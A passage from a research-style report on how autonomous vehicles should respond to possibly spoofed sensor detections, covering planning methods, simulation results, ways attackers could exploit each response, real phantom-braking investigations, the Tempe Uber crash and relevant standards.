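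However, this works only if the checks' errors are independent. Two LiDAR checks may both flag a glass door because beams pass through it, so the second alarm adds little evidence. A radar or thermal camera would add more, provided it can detect that kind of object.

Braking can injure people. Sudden braking caused rear-end crashes in the *MirrorGuard* simulations, so B is more than a few seconds' delay. But even if an unnecessary stop were as harmful as a collision, the threshold would be 50 per cent. With the check in the example, ignoring the obstacle makes sense only if braking for nothing is more than 1,000 times as bad as hitting something real. The danger of braking is a better reason to brake less abruptly than to ignore the obstacle.

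According to *Vision Zero* (2019), manufacturers set automatic emergency braking to produce very few false alarms, and accept that it will miss more real obstacles, because it acts in the last seconds before a crash and can frighten the driver or surprise the car behind. The paper argues that braking earlier, with a limit on how suddenly the force changes, makes a false alarm less dangerous, so the system can react to more obstacles and operate at higher speeds.

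### Responses between ignoring and full braking

The cost rule compares only two choices, but a vehicle has others. For example, it can make a minimal-risk stop, which means stopping in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder.

| Response | If the obstacle is real | If it is a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the obstacle | The vehicle may hit it | No disruption |
| Look again before reacting | Braking starts later | The phantom may disappear first |
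| Slow down gently | The vehicle can still stop if it starts early enough | A short delay |
| Change lane | The vehicle avoids it if the other lane is clear | An unnecessary manoeuvre |
| Distrust one sensor | The other sensors have to detect it | The phantom disappears if only that sensor is under attack |
| Minimal-risk stop | The vehicle stops if it has enough room | The vehicle is out of service and may block traffic |
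| Ask for remote help | An operator can confirm it, after a delay | An operator can dismiss it, after a delay |
| Brake fully | The best chance of stopping in time | A risk of injury and rear-end crashes |

Ignoring an obstacle is harder to justify when the vehicle can slow gently instead. Suppose full braking for a phantom does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real obstacle does 1,000. Slowing gently does 0.1 units of harm if the obstacle is a phantom, and 0.2 if it is real because the vehicle has to brake harder later. Slowing gently is then the best choice whenever the probability of spoofing is between 18 and 99.99 per cent. The vehicle should brake fully below that range and ignore the obstacle only above it.

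The motion planner in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) already reacts to an object according to the probability that it exists, and always keeps an evasive manoeuvre available. The paper points out that an ordinary planner brakes or swerves for any object on its list, however doubtful, and then abandons the manoeuvre when the object disappears.

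Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, simulated a vehicle that detects a slow car 15 metres ahead, with a 50 per cent probability that the car exists. The planner prepares one path that brakes and one that continues, and gives them equal weight. The two paths are identical for the first 0.4 seconds, so the vehicle doesn't have to commit to either yet. The planner must also keep full braking possible throughout. The vehicle slowed more gently than one with a conventional planner, both when the detection disappeared after 0.3 seconds and when it persisted.

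Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, tested a similar method on many more obstacles. A simulated car drove for 30 minutes and encountered 900 possible obstacles, most of them false. Its planner prepared a separate path for each combination of real and false obstacles ahead, and these paths were identical for the first second. The cost in the table combines acceleration, distance from the intended line and deviation from the intended speed.

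| False obstacles | Treat every obstacle as real | Plan for each possibility | Know in advance which are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 1.79 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The car avoided every real obstacle, and planning for each possibility removed 65 to 74 per cent of the performance penalty from not knowing which obstacles were real. However, the simulated detector always identified false obstacles once the car got close enough. A good LiDAR phantom can stay convincing as the car approaches, and the car would then still have to stop for it.

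### Waiting for confirmation in closed-loop tests

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, added false objects to a simulated car's list of detections and removed real ones. The false objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of motorway runs. When the car ahead disappeared from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, the simulated car crashed in 27.3 per cent of runs.

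They then tested three changes to the controller, none of which tried to identify an attack:

| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Require three consecutive detections before emergency braking | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops |
| Limit how quickly the braking force can change | Average jerk 41.2% lower |
| Slow down when detections become unstable | Crashes from disappearing cars down from 27.3% to 9.4%; journeys 6.8% longer |
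| All three together | 68.9% fewer crashes; 54.1% fewer false emergency stops |

The three-detection rule probably worked so well because most of the phantoms that caused braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. A phantom that an attacker kept in place for a full second would pass the rule. The results don't show how much the rule alone delayed braking for real obstacles.

The figures also need some caution because they seem inconsistent. Without an attack, the controller was supposed to brake when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away, and it braked in 6.1 per cent of runs. Yet the shortest time to collision that Ganiuly and colleagues report for those runs is 1.6 seconds.

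*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) gives a clearer measure of the risk of waiting. It describes a backup braking system that needs several consecutive scans before it acts. In simulations of objects crossing the vehicle's path, the system braked unnecessarily in 1.12 per cent of harmless cases and failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 collisions that braking could have prevented (about 24 per cent). The developers accept these missed collisions because they expect the main driving system to handle any crossing object that stays visible for several scans. A vehicle that relied on the backup alone would be much less safe.

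### Driving on without a trusted sensor

If a check can identify which sensor is under attack, the vehicle can stop using that sensor and keep driving with the others. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents a method that identifies the attacked sensors and disconnects them from the control loop before the vehicle tries to recover.

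Disconnecting the sensor may not be enough. *SpecGuard* (2024) found that a vehicle's normal controller overcompensates during an attack, even when software corrects the false readings. It proposes switching to a separate recovery policy.

Sometimes the vehicle can't determine which readings are false. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), which deals with aircraft control, describes earlier work that calculates every state consistent with the readings and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. When an obstacle on the road may be a phantom, there are two such states, one with the obstacle and one without it. Moving into an empty lane is safe in both, and so is stopping if nobody is close behind. In heavy traffic, there may be no action safe in both.

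### How attackers can exploit each response

If a car deletes obstacles flagged as spoofed, an attacker can cause a collision by making a real object look spoofed, for example by adding points to the shadow behind a pedestrian. Hau and colleagues call this an invalidation attack. A car that brakes for every obstacle would still stop for that pedestrian.

If the vehicle waits for confirmation, an attacker can hide a real object long enough to reset the count. Flickering detections can also disturb the vehicle even if no object is ever confirmed. In Ganiuly and colleagues' simulations, objects that appeared and disappeared in alternate frames made the car repeatedly brake and accelerate in 52.4 per cent of runs, and in 61.2 per cent when another car was cutting in.

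A policy of changing lanes lets an attacker influence where the vehicle goes. In tests reported in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, malicious software inside a LiDAR inserted person-like objects across a vehicle's path. The vehicle tried to steer around them, but the software kept adding more until the vehicle aborted its mission. On a public road, an attacker could place a phantom so that steering around it would take the vehicle towards oncoming traffic.

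An attacker can also make a vehicle stop relying on a working sensor. If flooding a LiDAR with false points causes the vehicle to rely on its cameras, a projected image may then be enough to fool it. In another test in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, the malicious software made the LiDAR report an error, and the vehicle made an emergency stop even though its camera showed a clear path.

Always stopping is the safest response to a single uncertain obstacle, but it lets anyone who can create an obstacle stop the vehicle. The obstacle doesn't have to be spoofed. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched three planning programs from Apollo and Autoware for situations where harmless objects make a vehicle too cautious. They found nine weaknesses. Eight could prevent the vehicle from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently, and the ninth caused an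 emergency stop.

Apollo can stop a car for cardboard boxes outside its lane, even when the car would fit between them. The program starts with the full width of the lane and keeps 40 centimetres away from any stationary object on either side. If the remaining space is narrower than the car's 2.11 metres, it treats the lane as blocked. Boxes just outside both edges can therefore take up to 80 centimetres from the usable width, enough to block any lane narrower than 2.91 metres. A spoofing check can't prevent this, because the boxes are real.

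Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might use such an attack to damage a robotaxi service, or that someone might block the road outside a fire station. They also describe a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones, though the cones weren't blocking the road. It called remote operators twice, which made the problem worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. The trip took over ten minutes longer than it should have.

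Remote help is harder to provide when many vehicles need it at once. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for assistance when they are unsure what to do. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If each drove ten hours a day and raised one false spoofing alarm per 100 hours, operators would receive about 100 extra requests a day, which they could probably handle if the requests were spread out.

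A power cut that month disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals in one day, but sometimes requested an operator's confirmation that it was safe to proceed. The requests created a backlog, and some waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended the service and began changing the software so that cars could proceed more decisively during power cuts.

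Nobody attacked the cars that day, but an attacker could try to produce a similar backlog by triggering alarms in many vehicles. Axios warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency services during a disaster. Stanford CIS noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to move particular cars first to free the rest. An attacker might therefore need to stop only a few cars to trap others whose sensors were working normally.

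## False braking and missed obstacles on public roads

Even without an attacker, vehicles on public roads have braked when nothing was there and have hit objects that their sensors had detected. Drivers have reported the false braking thousands of times, and a few well-documented crashes show how the collisions happen.

### Braking for nothing

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y because drivers complained of sudden braking at motorway speeds. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counts 354 complaints in nine months. When the agency closed the investigation in June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars and 25,900 reports, mostly from Tesla's own records, according to *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The same document links the reports to 3,547 individual cars, so many probably came from the same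 owners. No report involved a crash or an injury.

The car typically lost 16 to 32 kilometres an hour in one to three seconds, and the driver, seeing no vehicle ahead, pressed the accelerator to override the braking. This braking happened only when adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance systems was on. NHTSA treated it as separate from automatic emergency braking, which is always active and sounds a warning when it intervenes.

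Many drivers described sunny roads with shadows across them. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was also consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A shadow can look like an object to a camera but doesn't reflect radar, so losing the radar could plausibly have made such errors more common, though the agency didn't establish that it had.

Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaints had also risen and fallen with news coverage, so the updates may not explain the whole decline. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

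Investigations of emergency braking at other manufacturers include crashes and injuries:

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Alleged crashes | Reports of injury | Investigation upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–22 | 2,997,604 | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 | 93 | April 2024 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | 4 | December 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | January 2025 |
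| Daimler lorries, 2017–22 | About 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13, plus one with a death | October 2025 |

All four investigations have reached engineering analysis, the last step before the agency can seek a recall, according to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*.

The largest investigation into false braking began in 2022 and covered an estimated 1.7 million Hondas and six alleged crashes, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). TFLcar's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Honda Phantom Braking Issue Affecting 3 Million Cars* puts the total at nearly three million cars after NHTSA added later model years. Honda suggested that some customers didn't understand the system's limits. Many owners told NHTSA that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had called it normal.

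In April 2026, a jury sided with Honda in a class action over phantom braking in the 2017–19 CR-V and 2018–20 Accord. Honda had argued that a perfect system isn't possible and that imperfections don't make a system legally defective, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. Three months later, Honda announced a software update for the same models and years, issued as a product update rather than a recall. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) attributes possible unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues".

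Daimler told NHTSA that most false activations were very short and slowed the lorry by about 8 kilometres an hour, but 24 of the 347 reports involved a crash. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (NHTSA, 2025) compares braking systems on the same lorry models. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, while lorries with another system, OnGuard, had a much lower rate of claims. This suggests that the braking system, rather than the roads or the drivers, is the main source of the problem. The investigation was still active in April 2026, when NHTSA sent Daimler *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026).

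Volkswagen, like Honda, suggested that some customers misunderstood the system, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists three injury incidents for the Honda Insight and Passport in its table but two in its text.

These numbers are not rates per kilometre and can't be used to rank manufacturers fairly. An owner is more likely to report braking that caused a crash than a brief slowdown, and Tesla's records contain many events that owners of other cars might never have reported.

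### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her.

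| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her |
| 5.2 | Other | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Predicted movement along the next lane, or none |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
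| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted movement along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found that steering would no longer work, and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow the car and sounded an alarm |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions would have shown the pedestrian moving steadily across the road. Without them, the software treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would probably follow its lane. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

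Uber had introduced the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because the software sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist and could make the car brake or swerve violently in response. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard or find another path. The delay also gave the safety driver a chance to take over, but she was looking at her phone.

Skipping the delay would have reduced the speed of the impact but probably not prevented it. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 69 kilometres an hour. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 26 metres to stop. The earlier prediction errors had left too little time for ordinary braking.

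Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because it could conflict with the self-driving system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking turned on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the delay and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. Uber said that in a simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

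The delay resembles a spoofing check that waits for confirmation, and the lost history is a warning for temporal checks that delete suspicious objects.

### Robotaxis

A vehicle can also hit an object it has detected because its planner underestimates the damage a collision would cause. In May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles to update their software, which had given the pole a low damage score.

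A car can also hit a visible object because its software predicts the object's movement incorrectly. In December 2023, two Waymo cars struck the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an unusual angle, and the software predicted the pickup's path incorrectly. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles. In 2025, it recalled another 1,212 because vehicles running older software could hit chains, gates and similar barriers.

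In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software then wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash.

Robotaxis have also braked too readily. NHTSA began investigating Cruise's hard braking in December 2022, and the company recalled about 1,200 vehicles over it in August 2024. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 258 vehicles for unexpected hard braking in 2025. NHTSA had investigated Zoox after two motorcyclists ran into the backs of its test cars. These recalls cover unsuitable reactions to real road users as well as braking when nothing was there, so they don't measure phantom braking alone.

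### What the rules test

FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, requires the feature on all new light vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified parts of the standard in November 2024, six months after the agency adopted it. The 2024 rules set a general compliance date of September 2029.

Most of its tests check whether a car avoids hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but two check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate on the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The car travels at 80 kilometres an hour in both, and the system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared).

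These tests check for two familiar causes of false braking. A system could pass both and still brake for a tree's shadow, a reflected car or an injected point cloud, which the tests don't include. The Tesla complaints are also largely outside the standard's scope, because the braking came from cruise control and driver assistance rather than from the emergency system.

ISO 21448, a broader international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a camera network that mistakes a shadow for a car can be working as built, and Uber's one-second delay also worked as designed. Developers who follow the standard identify known dangerous situations, look for undiscovered ones, and reduce the risk from both. The standard applies to both unnecessary braking and missed obstacles, but it doesn't set one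 acceptable false-alarm rate for every vehicle.

ISO 21448 also leaves out cyberattacks. A ghost car reflected by a shop window therefore falls under that standard, while an attacker's injected copy of it falls under cybersecurity rules, even if the vehicle receives identical points from both. Engineers who split the work strictly between two teams could miss that one defence might have to handle both cases.

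UN Regulation 155, the main binding cybersecurity rule for cars, has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them, and monitor attacks after the vehicles are sold. The regulation's list of example threats includes interference with sensors, but it doesn't define a standard spoofed object that every car must reject or limit the share of real obstacles that a spoofing check may flag as fake. The US doesn't apply the regulation, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance for car makers is voluntary.

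### Has anyone spoofed a vehicle on a public road?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker injecting a false LiDAR, radar or camera object into someone else's vehicle on a public road. Researchers carried out the known demonstrations, mostly in laboratories, on test tracks or with their own vehicles.

There have been easier ways to stop a robotaxi than spoofing its sensors. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, an inexpensive method that requires no knowledge of the sensor. The cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cone.

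No attack has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. A driver whose car brakes for an injected object sees an empty road, as the Tesla drivers did. If any of the 25,900 reports resulted from an attack, the complaint would look like the others. An attack that hid a real object would look like an ordinary detection failure.

The vehicle's own records may not reveal whether spoofing caused it to brake. The event data recorder in an ordinary car stores data such as speed and brake use from the seconds around a crash, but not normally point clouds or video. Braking that ends without a collision may leave no record. Robotaxi companies can save much more, but even a complete point cloud doesn't show where the light came from. Investigators would have to look for indirect signs, such as a contradiction between sensors or several cars braking for the same invisible object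 at one junction.

The patterns in the public investigations make attacks an unlikely explanation for most false braking. An attacker beside the road would have little reason to target lorries with Detroit Assurance but not the same models with OnGuard. The braking systems under investigation also rely mainly on cameras and radar, so a laser built to spoof LiDAR wouldn't explain the complaints.

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to provide data for forensic analysis of attempted and successful attacks. But it doesn't explicitly require cars to keep their raw sensor signals, which may be the only record of where a false return came from.
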